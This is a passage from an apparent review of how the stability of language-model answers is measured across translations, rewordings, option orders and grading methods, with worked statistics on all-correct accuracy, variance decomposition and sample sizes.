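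*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) raises this problem for health advice, where treatment expectations and health systems differ between countries. It points out that studies usually assume, without justification, that the answer should be the same in every language. Testers can avoid much of the problem by naming the country in the question. ECLeKTic's reviewers did something similar when they changed a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* to specify the Israeli version.

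### Was the question understood?

Weak command of a language is harder to separate from weak recall. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that people did better than the models on comprehension questions, except that GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian were about level with people. If a model misunderstands a question, its wrong answer shows little about how stable its knowledge is.

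One check is to include questions that don't depend on local knowledge. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and translated them into English with GPT-5.5. The table compares subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the answer is the same everywhere, with facts found mainly in local sources.

| Model | Same everywhere: original language | Same everywhere: English | Local facts: original language | Local facts: English |
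|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

Llama did much worse in the original languages even on mathematics and science, so it probably had trouble understanding many of the questions. The three stronger models did better in the original languages, especially on local facts. Poor command of English can't explain that, but faulty translations might, since people didn't check all of them. Translation errors could also account for Gemini's loss of nearly 6 points in English on questions where location makes no difference. On local facts, each of the three models lost 5 to 6 points more than it did on those questions. Some of this extra loss may occur because the models' recall depends on the language of the question,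 and some because local names are hard to translate.

Models get other questions wrong in every language, so there is no correct answer to lose in translation. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about national statistics, each naming the country it concerned. In English, the models averaged about 50% on questions about the United States and the United Kingdom but 20% on those about Nigeria. GPT-5.6 got 28% of the Nigerian questions right in English and 22% in Yorùbá, which tens of millions of people speak.

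Afolabi and colleagues also asked the Nigerian questions in local languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points, and they concluded that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact. That goes too far, because the model still had to understand a question in Yorùbá, and the test can't separate misunderstood questions from failures of recall. On their questions about the US and UK, average accuracy fell from about 50% in English to 27% in Yorùbá, so the models must have failed in Yorùbá on many facts they could give in English.

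## Is the instability in the model or in the test?

Both the model and the test contribute to the instability. Crude grading produced some of the largest reported swings in scores, and faulty rewordings probably still account for much of the fragility measured in strong models. But many answers change with the wording even when people or careful automatic graders check them.

### Faults that look like fragility

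Srikanth and colleagues had crowd workers reword problems. One problem asks whether a new fact, "You are too lazy to get out of bed", supports or weakens the statement "It's okay to cancel a job interview". A worker changed the fact to feeling too sick to get up, which reverses the correct answer because sickness is a good reason to cancel. A model that judged both versions correctly would be marked wrong on the second, because it would be scored against the original answer. Srikanth and colleagues rejected the rewording because of this change in meaning, which researchers call *meaning drift*.

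Some questions are faulty before anyone rewords them. South Africa has three capitals, so a model that answers Pretoria to one wording and Cape Town to another may seem to go from right to wrong, although both answers are defensible. A wrong answer key can instead penalize a model whose answers are stable. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and is now Astana again. If the key still has the old name, a model that always answers Astana never gets credit.

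Unclear instructions also make scores less stable. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that scores were lower and more variable when prompts lacked clear instructions or didn't list the categories to choose from. Adding the instructions or a few worked examples reduced the problem.

A rewording can also keep the meaning but use phrasing that few people would write. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 prompt templates for questions about stories, one of which introduces every story as a fragment "retrieved from Galactic Chronicles". A model's failure on such a prompt is real, but few users will ever see it.

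### Why all-correct accuracy is so exposed

Suppose a model answers every question correctly in any valid wording, and each question has five rewordings. If 5% of the rewordings are defective and the model fails every defective one, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The model therefore fails at least one rewording for 23% of the questions, even though its mean accuracy on the rewordings falls by only 5 points. At a defect rate of 2%, it fails at least one for about 10% of the questions.

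| Defective rewordings | Fall in mean accuracy | Fall in majority vote (5 rewordings) | Fall in all-correct (5) | Fall in all-correct (8) | Fall in all-correct (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | under 0.1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2% | 2 points | under 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 5% | 5 points | 0.1 | 23 | 34 | 46 |

These figures assume that the defects are scattered at random. If most of them occur in the same questions, fewer sets are affected. In the extreme case, a 5% defect rate would affect only 5% of the sets.

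Grading errors add up in the same way. A grader that misreads one correct answer in a hundred would make a perfectly stable model fail 11% of sets with 12 variants.

### When the grader misreads the answer

Sclar and colleagues found 76-point swings in 2023. Hua and colleagues later suspected that much of the variation in such studies came from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question.

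They graded the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the options' probabilities for multiple-choice questions and counted shared words for story questions, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the key had "50 years". In the second method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the key and the answer, and decided whether the answer matched the key.

Under conventional grading, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the model judge. For Llama-2-7B, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with the judge. Its average score rose from 37% to 56% because the judge accepted answers that the conventional method had missed.

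Some of the templates help explain this. One asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies will begin with "I", so the probability that its reply starts with a given option doesn't reliably indicate its choice. The two methods therefore differ in what they measure as well as in how lenient they are.

Rule-based grading can also work well. Hua and colleagues graded mathematics answers with rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the scores were about as stable as those from the judge.

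Rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the order of those models still depended heavily on the template.

### What careful grading leaves

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The researchers take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

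The same result means that 27% of the questions had mixed results, as did 48% of those on GPQA. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed, yet its answers to 7 of the 50 hand-graded questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. The study makes a good case that average scores are steadier than earlier work suggested, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

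Later work supports this distinction. The July 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers by their meaning and still found many that changed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) extended the work to more than 20 models and six benchmarks. The median model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of MMLU questions, and 20 to 24% of questions on the two mathematics benchmarks and a test of tool use.

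The October study also measured how much correctness varies when the wording stays the same. Even with random sampling off, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness 0.2 to 4.9% of the time, because the software that runs a model isn't perfectly repeatable. Runs with two different wordings differed up to 16.4% of the time. With sampling on, the wording mattered more than chance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings.

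That comparison rules out chance as the main cause of the changes, but it can't rule out faulty rewordings, which also have an effect only when the wording changes.

When a model grades the answers, its verdicts may also depend on how the tester words the grading instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. With 20 trials per question, one judge's majority verdict was the same under both sets of instructions for 8 of 10 questions, and the other's was the same for 7. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a key. Replying to Hua and colleagues, *JudgeSense* (2026) argues more generally that a judge may reduce a benchmark's sensitivity to wording but also add some of its own, so testers should measure how sensitive the judge is.

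Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with the students overall, and that replacing it with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. The judge and the students agreed least on the story questions, where the students also disagreed most with one another.

### How the July study checked its rewordings

Faghih and colleagues used one of the more thorough procedures in this literature. Each step removes some bad rewordings and misses others.

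- **Constrained generation.** GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question with instructions to keep its meaning, intent and sentiment. The instructions discourage drift but can't prevent it. If the random tip for a rewording was to compress the sentence, for instance, the model might drop a condition from a word problem.
- **Overlap filter.** A program counted the words that the rewording shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, and kept the rewording only if the result was below 0.8. This removes near-copies. It also removes valid changes of word order. "The capital of Wales is which city?" shares every word with "Which city is the capital of Wales?", so the filter would discard it. The filter doesn't check meaning at all.
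- **Model judge.** GPT-4.1-mini then decided whether the two questions were interchangeable. This should catch added or missing conditions. But the same model wrote the rewordings, so it may overlook its own mistakes.
- **Two-way entailment check.** A smaller model tested whether each question followed from the other. If a rewording drops a detail, the original may still imply the rewording, but the rewording no longer implies the original. The check can catch losses of this kind, though its model learned mainly from pairs of statements, and it is less clear what it means for one question to follow from another.
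- **Human audit.** The five human reviewers agreed with the automatic verdict for 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. An audit estimates how often the procedure errs, but leaves any errors outside the sample in place. These percentages compare people with the procedure, so they don't show how often the people agreed among themselves.

A judge can miss an obvious error even when it didn't write the rewording. In an example from Tran, one model reworded "What is the capital of France" as a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and a different model judged that the meaning was the same. Tran's checks still exposed two defects in the program that made the edits.

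Romanou and colleagues used a different standard, accepting an edit if it left the correct answer unchanged and kept all the information needed to find it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard. If the remaining 0.2% were all defective, a stable model would fail only about 1% of sets with five variants.

Yu and colleagues needed a strict check because they had trained their program to provoke errors, and changing a question's meaning is an easy way to do that. Their human reviewers rejected any rewording that added, removed or changed a key entity, relation or condition.

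*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* relied partly on much weaker evidence that its rewordings kept the original meaning. It added them to the test in reverse order and took the nearly unchanged pattern of inconsistency as support. But the pattern would also stay the same if a fixed share of the rewordings were faulty.

### How many faulty rewordings got through?

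The results for GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, are the most suspect. In the lower of the July study's two sets of all-correct figures, ten model configurations with headline accuracies of 94 to 96% had all-correct accuracies of 67 to 74%. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 8B lost 24% of its correct answers on GSM8K but only 6% on the harder problems in MATH-500.

Faulty rewordings would explain why a model seems so much more fragile on easier problems and why ten configurations ended up so close together, both of which would otherwise be strange. GSM8K questions had 8.44 rewordings on average, so if about 3.4% of them were faulty, that would account for GPT-4.1's entire fall from 94.0% to 70.0%. Faulty rewordings would also help explain why mean accuracy on GSM8K fell for every model, because they often turn a right answer wrong but seldom do the reverse.

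The audit is consistent with a defect rate of that size, since people disagreed with the procedure on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs. The true rate could be lower, because some disagreements may have been over harmless differences.

Faghih and colleagues then required each rewording to pass checks by a second model as well as GPT-4.1-mini. With this stricter check, human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often the result on the original wording differed from the majority vote.

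| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Average rewordings per question | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |

The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is. That seems right for Qwen-3 0.6B. But for the two GPT-4.1 models, adding GPT-5 as a judge removed between a third and a half of the mismatches, though that is only about a dozen questions per model.

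The table also uses a majority vote, which scattered defects barely affect, so all-correct accuracy would be a harder test of the procedure. Faghih and colleagues report that the gap between any-correct and all-correct accuracy stayed substantial under the stricter checks, but they show the gap only in charts.

The October study provides better evidence that the models differ in stability. It used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, neither of which wrote the rewordings, and gave every model the same ones. Four models were within 2.8 points of one another in accuracy on GSM8K, but their all-correct accuracies differed by up to 11.1 points. Faulty rewordings should lower the scores of equally accurate models by about the same amount, so most of that difference probably comes from the models. Faulty rewordings may still limit the all-correct accuracy that even a perfectly stable model can reach.

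### Strict checks can make a test too easy

A stricter check may discard more valid rewordings along with the faulty ones. Adding GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge removed nearly half of the GSM8K rewordings. If the remaining rewordings are the ones closest to the original questions, the test will miss some real fragility, a problem called *coverage bias*.

For ParaNLU, Srikanth and colleagues collected rewordings written by people. The workers who wrote them saw the whole problem, and the screen showed how much their wording overlapped with the original as they typed, which encouraged them to vary it. The researchers considered an automatic entailment check but found it too strict for such loose rewordings. It would probably reject the one that turned a discount into 10% off with a coupon, because the original mentions neither the coupon nor the amount.

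They also had two programs, one of them a version of GPT-3, reword the same 1,000 problems. One of the researchers checked these rewordings by the same standard and kept 7,295. The human rewordings differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure than the automatic ones did. RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic rewordings in three of the four datasets, so a test using only those rewordings would have made the model look more stable.

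The automatic rewordings were also 3 to 4% more likely to pass a two-way entailment check, which suggests that such a filter would favour the easier ones. Another explanation for RoBERTa's results is that the human rewordings were harder because they were looser. Connecting a coupon with a discount takes some extra reasoning, and the model may be getting that reasoning wrong.

Rewording by a language model may also make questions easier. Romanou and colleagues found that rewording by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' scores and sometimes raised those of open models. They suggest that the rewording may standardise the language, or that models may do better on text written by a model.

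Faghih and colleagues describe their July figures as conservative lower bounds on instability, since a finite set of rewordings leaves out many that users would write. Adding valid rewordings can indeed only reveal more fragile answers, but faulty rewordings push the figures up. The published number is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound unless the rate of faulty rewordings is known to be very small.

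### What to disclose about the variants

Readers can judge these errors only if a study describes its variants in some detail. The most useful information would be:

- who or what wrote the variants, with which instructions, and whether the same model also checked them
- the standard for equivalence: the same meaning, or only the same correct answer
- how many variants each check rejected, with examples, and how many remained for each question
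- the size of the human audit, how often the reviewers agreed with one another, and what share of the *accepted* variants they considered faulty
- how the study graded the answers, how often the grader was wrong, and how often correctness changed when the same wording ran twice

The study should also calculate how much all-correct accuracy a perfectly stable model would lose because of faulty rewordings, given the study's defect rate. For example, with eight rewordings per question and 2% of them faulty, the model would lose about 15 points. The study could report this expected loss beside the measured one.

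Publishing the variants and the individual answers lets other researchers look for faults that the checks missed. Faghih and colleagues released the rewordings, the models' full answers and the judges' grades from their October study. Rewordings that nearly every strong model gets wrong are a good place to start, but someone still has to read them, because they may be valid and just hard.

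## How many variants are needed to measure the stability of one answer?

Showing that a single answer is stable takes dozens of variants. Studies of rewording usually test four to twelve per question, which is enough to describe a model's average stability over a benchmark but gives little information about any one answer.

We want to estimate θ, the probability that the model answers the item correctly on a randomly drawn variant. Suppose it answers correctly on five random variants out of five. A model that fails on 45% of all variants would do this about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So with 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the failure rate, 1 − θ, is below about 45%.

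After n correct answers and no failures, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table shows how many variants it takes to bring the bound below a chosen level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Variants needed if none fails | Variants needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With 59 variants of each question, a benchmark of 1,000 questions requires 59,000 answers from every model. The tester also has to fix the number of variants in advance, because adding more after each failure gives extra chances to reach the target.

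### Random draws from which wordings?

The calculation assumes that the variants are independent random draws from a defined population of wordings, such as all the ways customers have put a question to a bank's help line. Variants written for a test seldom meet this assumption. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used GPT-4o mini to write all five rewordings of a question in one reply, with an instruction to make each one unique. Wordings chosen to differ may cover a wider range of phrasings than five random draws, but the formula doesn't apply to them. If ten rewordings are instead small edits of two phrasings, ten correct answers provide little more evidence than two.

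Faghih and colleagues come closer to random sampling because they had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings under randomly chosen instructions. An estimate of θ from their data describes rewordings that GPT-4.1-mini writes and that pass the study's filters, but real users may phrase things quite differently.

Option order is simpler, because a tester can try all 24 orders of four options. A random sample also supports a stronger conclusion when there are so few orders. If 19 different orders chosen at random produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most one of the 24 fails.

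### All-correct accuracy falls as variants are added

If a model gets an item right with probability θ on each variant, independently of the others, it gets all k variants right with probability θᵏ. The table gives this probability for several values.

| θ | 1 variant | 5 variants | 10 variants | 20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
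| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At θ = 0.9, a model fails at least one of five variants on 41% of items, and at least one of ten on 65%. A study that tests more variants will therefore report a lower all-correct accuracy for the same model.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that models gave a single consistent answer to a smaller share of questions with each added rewording. Adding a wording can never raise that share for any model, so the decline alone shows only that some answers are fragile. It does not establish that the models become increasingly confused, which is how the researchers interpret it.

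The number of variants can also change within one study. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge of their reworded grade-school mathematics questions, the average number of variants per question fell from 8.44 to 4.37. For an item with θ = 0.97, that change alone raises the chance of answering every variant correctly from about 77% to 88%. Any gain in all-correct accuracy after adding the second judge would therefore be partly due to having fewer variants.

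A worst-case rate doesn't measure how often correct answers fail a single rewording. Yu and colleagues found that about 26% of GPT-5's correct answers failed at least one of five rewordings. The failure rate per rewording could be anywhere from about 5%, if each of those answers failed only once, to 26%, if each failed all five times. Yu and colleagues therefore report the error rate for a single rewording alongside the worst case.

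### Comparing studies with different numbers of variants

Suppose a model gets c of n variants right, and a tester wants to know how it would do on a set of only k. The chance that k variants picked from the n are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With n = 10, c = 9 and k = 5, this is 126/252, or 0.5. The one failure is among the five chosen variants half the time.

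Averaging over items gives the all-correct accuracy for sets of k variants. Here is the result for the example of five capital cities with four wordings each:

| Variants per set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-correct accuracy | 55% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The first figure is mean accuracy and the last is ordinary all-correct accuracy. Readers can compare two studies that used different numbers of variants at any size the studies have in common, provided both published their counts for each item.

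A simpler method is to raise the observed share of correct answers to the power k. In the example with ten variants, that gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out that this method overestimates all-correct accuracy on average. The curve θᵏ bends upwards, so overestimating θ raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The formula with combinations doesn't have this bias, because the answers to any set of k variants are all correct with probability θᵏ. However, it can't be used for sets larger than n.

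Researchers who test AI-written programs use the any-correct version, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that n must count independent attempts, and that the formula fails if n counts the test cases for a single program. Hand-picked wordings raise a similar problem. The formula still describes random subsets of those wordings, but it doesn't predict results on new ones.

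### Small samples overstate consistency

Paraphrastic consistency is the chance that a model answers two wordings of an item both correctly or both incorrectly. The formula from Srikanth and colleagues, which gives 0.775 for the five capitals, overestimates this chance when there are few wordings, because it includes pairs in which a wording is compared with itself, which always agree.

Counting only pairs of different wordings removes the problem. Four wordings make six pairs, and all six agree for Wales and Kazakhstan. Australia, Turkey and Canada each have one result that differs from the other three, so three of the six pairs agree for each. The average agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.70.

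With n wordings per item, the first method understates disagreement by a factor of (n − 1)/n. In the example, it gives 0.225 instead of 0.30. The correction shrinks as n grows, but with eight wordings per problem, close to the average in Srikanth and colleagues' data, it would still lower RoBERTa's consistency from 90.1% to about 88.7%. Comparisons between models tested on the same wordings would barely change.

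For the five capitals, correcting the bias also raises the estimated share of variance due to wording from 45% to about 60%.

### Starting from the correct answers

Many studies keep only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and then count how many of those answers fail in other wordings. Some failures are then inevitable, as they were in translation for Model B, which gets every item right in 80% of its wordings. On the selected questions, its accuracy falls from 100% in the original wording to 80% in any other, even though the original wording is no easier. With five rewordings, 67% of the selected answers fail at least once.

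Yu and colleagues' error rates and Faghih and colleagues' main flip rates are calculated on questions the models originally answered correctly. The losses of correct answers are real, but they don't show that the benchmark's own wordings are unusually easy.

One way to check is to select the items with each rewording in turn. In the capitals example, selecting with the original wording gives Wales, Australia and Turkey, and 4 of the 9 answers to their other wordings are wrong (44%). Selecting with each of the three rewordings gives 5 wrong answers out of 24 in total (21%). On a large benchmark, a gap that wide would suggest that the original wording had an advantage or that some rewordings were faulty. Equal rates would mean that the original was no different from the rest.

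Selection also distorts estimates of θ for single items. Suppose θ is 0.5, and a tester selects an item because the model answered its original wording correctly, then tries four rewordings. The model answers two of the four correctly on average, so counting the original raises the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. The tester should estimate θ from the rewordings alone.

### Separating wording from run-to-run noise

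When a model samples its output at random, running the same wording again shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured how much product recommendations changed when a prompt was repeated or lightly reworded. They asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, questions such as which customer-management software (CRM) is best. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 50 to 61% for two runs of the same prompt, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. It was 29% for light rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM".

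Repeated runs with the same wording already produce 39 to 50 points of mismatch, so rewording does not account for the whole 71% mismatch. The comparison is approximate because the repeated runs covered 50 prompts and the rewordings were based on about 20. Recommendations have no answer key, so the study measured changes in the answers, not in their correctness.

For right-or-wrong answers, the two sources can be separated exactly. Let p be the model's success rate on one particular wording, so that θ is the average of p over wordings. Then, for each item,

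θ(1 − θ) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term on the right is noise between runs, and the second is the effect of the wording. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the first term if they use the same wording, and twice the left-hand side if they use different wordings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rates in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* were 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings, so wording accounted for (17.2 − 6.6)/17.2, or about 62%, of the variation within a question.

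With many runs of each wording, a tester can also subtract the noise directly. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in simulated jobs that required a moral decision. One model had to decide, for example, whether to stop a chemical spill before it had a manager's permission. Each situation had five wordings, and each wording ran 100 times with random sampling on. Their correction is

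variance due to wording = s² − r(1 − r)/m,

where s² is the observed variance among the wordings' rates, r is the average rate and m is the number of runs per wording. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose a model takes an action in 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of runs under five wordings, with 100 runs per wording. The observed variance is 0.00625. Chance accounts for 0.6 × 0.4/100, or 0.0024, which leaves 0.00385. The standard deviation due to wording is then 6.2 points instead of the observed 7.9. With ten runs per wording, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.024, so the same five rates would be no evidence of a wording effect. If the subtraction gives a negative variance, setting it to zero makes the average over many questions slightly too high.

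The correction made little difference to the largest effects in Libert and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates under two wordings of the same situation differed by as much as 99 points, while chance rarely moves a rate based on 100 runs by more than ten points. These were moral decisions with no agreed right answer, so the result may not apply to factual questions.

Repeated runs are needed to separate the effects of wording from noise, but they are an inefficient way to estimate θ. With the figures for Qwen-3 8B, running 20 wordings once each would give a typical error of about 7 points per question, compared with about 11 for running five wordings four times each.

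### Borrowing information from other questions

A tester who can't run dozens of variants per question can make some use of the results on other questions. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that the values of θ across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The model treats each question's variants like tosses of a biased coin whose probability of heads is θ. Software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.

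The fitted curve gives the all-correct accuracy for any number of variants k as a product of k fractions:

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

With α = 4 and β = 1, mean accuracy is 80% and all-correct accuracy for five variants is 44%. At the same mean accuracy, all-correct accuracy would be 33% for Model B and 80% for Model A, whose results never change with the wording.

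The curve also changes the estimate for a single item with c correct answers out of n to (α + c)/(α + β + n). For five correct answers out of five, the estimate is 9/10 instead of 1.

How much pooling helps depends on the curve's shape. With α = 4 and β = 1, it takes 55 clean variants to conclude with 95% probability that an item's failure rate is below 5%, compared with 59 without pooling. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, about 20 clean variants are enough. Mean accuracy is 80% in both cases, but in the second, most items have θ close to 0 or 1. Fewer items fail occasionally, so a clean record is better evidence of stability. The risk of pooling is that an unusual item gets an estimate based on questions it doesn't resemble.

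Tironi and colleagues extended this approach by combining up to four beta curves. They tested it on 104 model-benchmark pairs, each with 80 recorded attempts per question. Using ten attempts per question, they predicted how often a model would succeed in all of 60 attempts. The average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for raising the observed share to the 60th power. They recommend the formula with combinations when k is no larger than the number of attempts, because it was more accurate in those cases.

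That test used repeated runs of the same question, so the method may do better or worse on rewordings. Extrapolation also depends on the assumed distribution of θ. Under a beta distribution, no item has a θ of exactly 1, so the predicted all-correct accuracy falls towards zero as k grows, but a real model may well answer some questions correctly in every sensible wording.

### Error bars for repeated answers

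Eight wordings of each of 1,000 questions produce 8,000 answers, but the answers aren't independent, because a model that gets one wording of a hard question wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Suppose mean accuracy is 85% and wording accounts for 38% of the variance. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.8 points, while the correct margin is 1.8 points.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole items. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight answers to each one. It recalculates the metric, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Jack and colleagues resampled groups of related prompts this way and got an interval of 22 to 36% for their 29% overlap. Resampling items shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions,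 but not how it would change with different wordings.

Regression is more useful when a study varies several things at once. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared four model families, six datasets and seven kinds of prompt change, including paraphrases, spelling mistakes and shuffled options. It used a *binomial generalized estimating equation*, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows answers to the same item to be correlated. The outcome was whether a variant's answer matched the model's most common answer to that item.

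The effect of each kind of change differed significantly between models and between datasets, so a single robustness score per model would hide these differences. On questions with a correct answer, models gave their most common answer for 94% of paraphrases but only 49% of option orders. The 49% figure is surprisingly low, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 69% on MMLU in the training study by Zheng and colleagues. The difference is hard to explain because Kamal and colleagues don't give exact model versions.

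Their outcome also depends on the number of variants. With only two variants, at least half the answers always match the most common one, so a kind of change with few variants tends to look more stable. The same regression with correctness as the outcome would avoid this problem.

### Thirty-two ways to ask each question

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy. They asked each question in 32 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four option orders, and either zero or two worked examples. They took each model's most probable letter as its answer, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

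They first calculated each model's accuracy in every configuration and divided the variance among those 32 scores by source:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Range of scores | Wording | Option order | Number of examples | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.0% | 26 points | 19% | 0% | 73% | 8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.3% | 8 points | 71% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 52 points | 29% | 0% | 41% | 29% |
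| Falcon3-7B | 94.5% | 1.6 points | 7% | 69% | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 1.1 points | 9% | 46% | 26% | 19% |

The main source of variance differs between models, even between two of the same size and almost the same accuracy. The largest models have so little variance that the estimated share from each source is unreliable. The 46% share for Qwen2.5-7B has an interval from 10 to 75%.

A share of 0% for option order means only that reordering left average accuracy unchanged. Individual answers may still have changed.

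A tester has to define the population of variants before estimating θ, as the results for Llama-3.2-3B show. The model's accuracy was 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with two. The drop was 10 to 12 points under three of the four wordings and 51 points under the fourth. It disappeared when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a conversation. A θ averaged over all 32 configurations would not describe the model's use either with or without examples. Li and Ni recommend averaging over wordings and option orders, which are seldom reported with a score, but keeping results with and without examples separate.

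They next asked how well one configuration shows which questions are hard for a model. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in correctness across questions that reflects lasting differences between the questions. Overall shifts in accuracy between configurations don't lower it. Reliability was at most 0.65 for every model on ARC-Easy and at most 0.62 on three other benchmarks. A separate beta-binomial calculation agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the 15 models. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose results with and without examples were too different to treat as one population.

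An accurate model's correct answers can be stable even when reliability is only 0.65. The chance that a correct answer becomes wrong in another random configuration is roughly (1 − g)(1 − A), where g is the reliability and A is mean accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a reliability of 0.65, about 1.3% of correct answers would become wrong, compared with about a third of wrong answers that would become right. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a reliability of 0.36, about 25% of correct answers would become wrong.

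Averaging over K configurations raises the reliability from g to Kg/(1 + (K − 1)g), the Spearman–Brown formula. With g = 0.65, five configurations give a reliability of 0.90 and all 32 give 0.98. Five are therefore enough to rank this model's questions fairly well by difficulty. But a question that the model answers correctly in all five could still, on that evidence alone, have a failure rate of up to 45%.

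## Does stability under rewording predict any other kind of reliability?

Stability under rewording only partly predicts other kinds of reliability. Models change their answers under pushback most easily on questions where their answers already vary, but many answers that look perfectly stable also change when someone argues against them. A model can also handle one kind of change well and another badly.

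The cleanest test would measure how often a model answers each question correctly across rewordings, then check whether its answers to the questions with high rates are also more likely to stay correct under another kind of challenge, such as a counter-argument. The studies that come closest measured stability in other ways, mostly by repeating a single wording.

### From one kind of change to another

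Besides factual questions, Kamal and colleagues tested opinion questions, such as those in the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. These are the average shares of variants that got the model's most common answer:

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 49% | 33% |
| Layout | 87% | 74% |
| Option labels | 83% | 77% |
| Reworded instructions | 94% | 89% |
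| Spelling mistakes | 94% | 92% |
| Synonyms | 94% | 93% |

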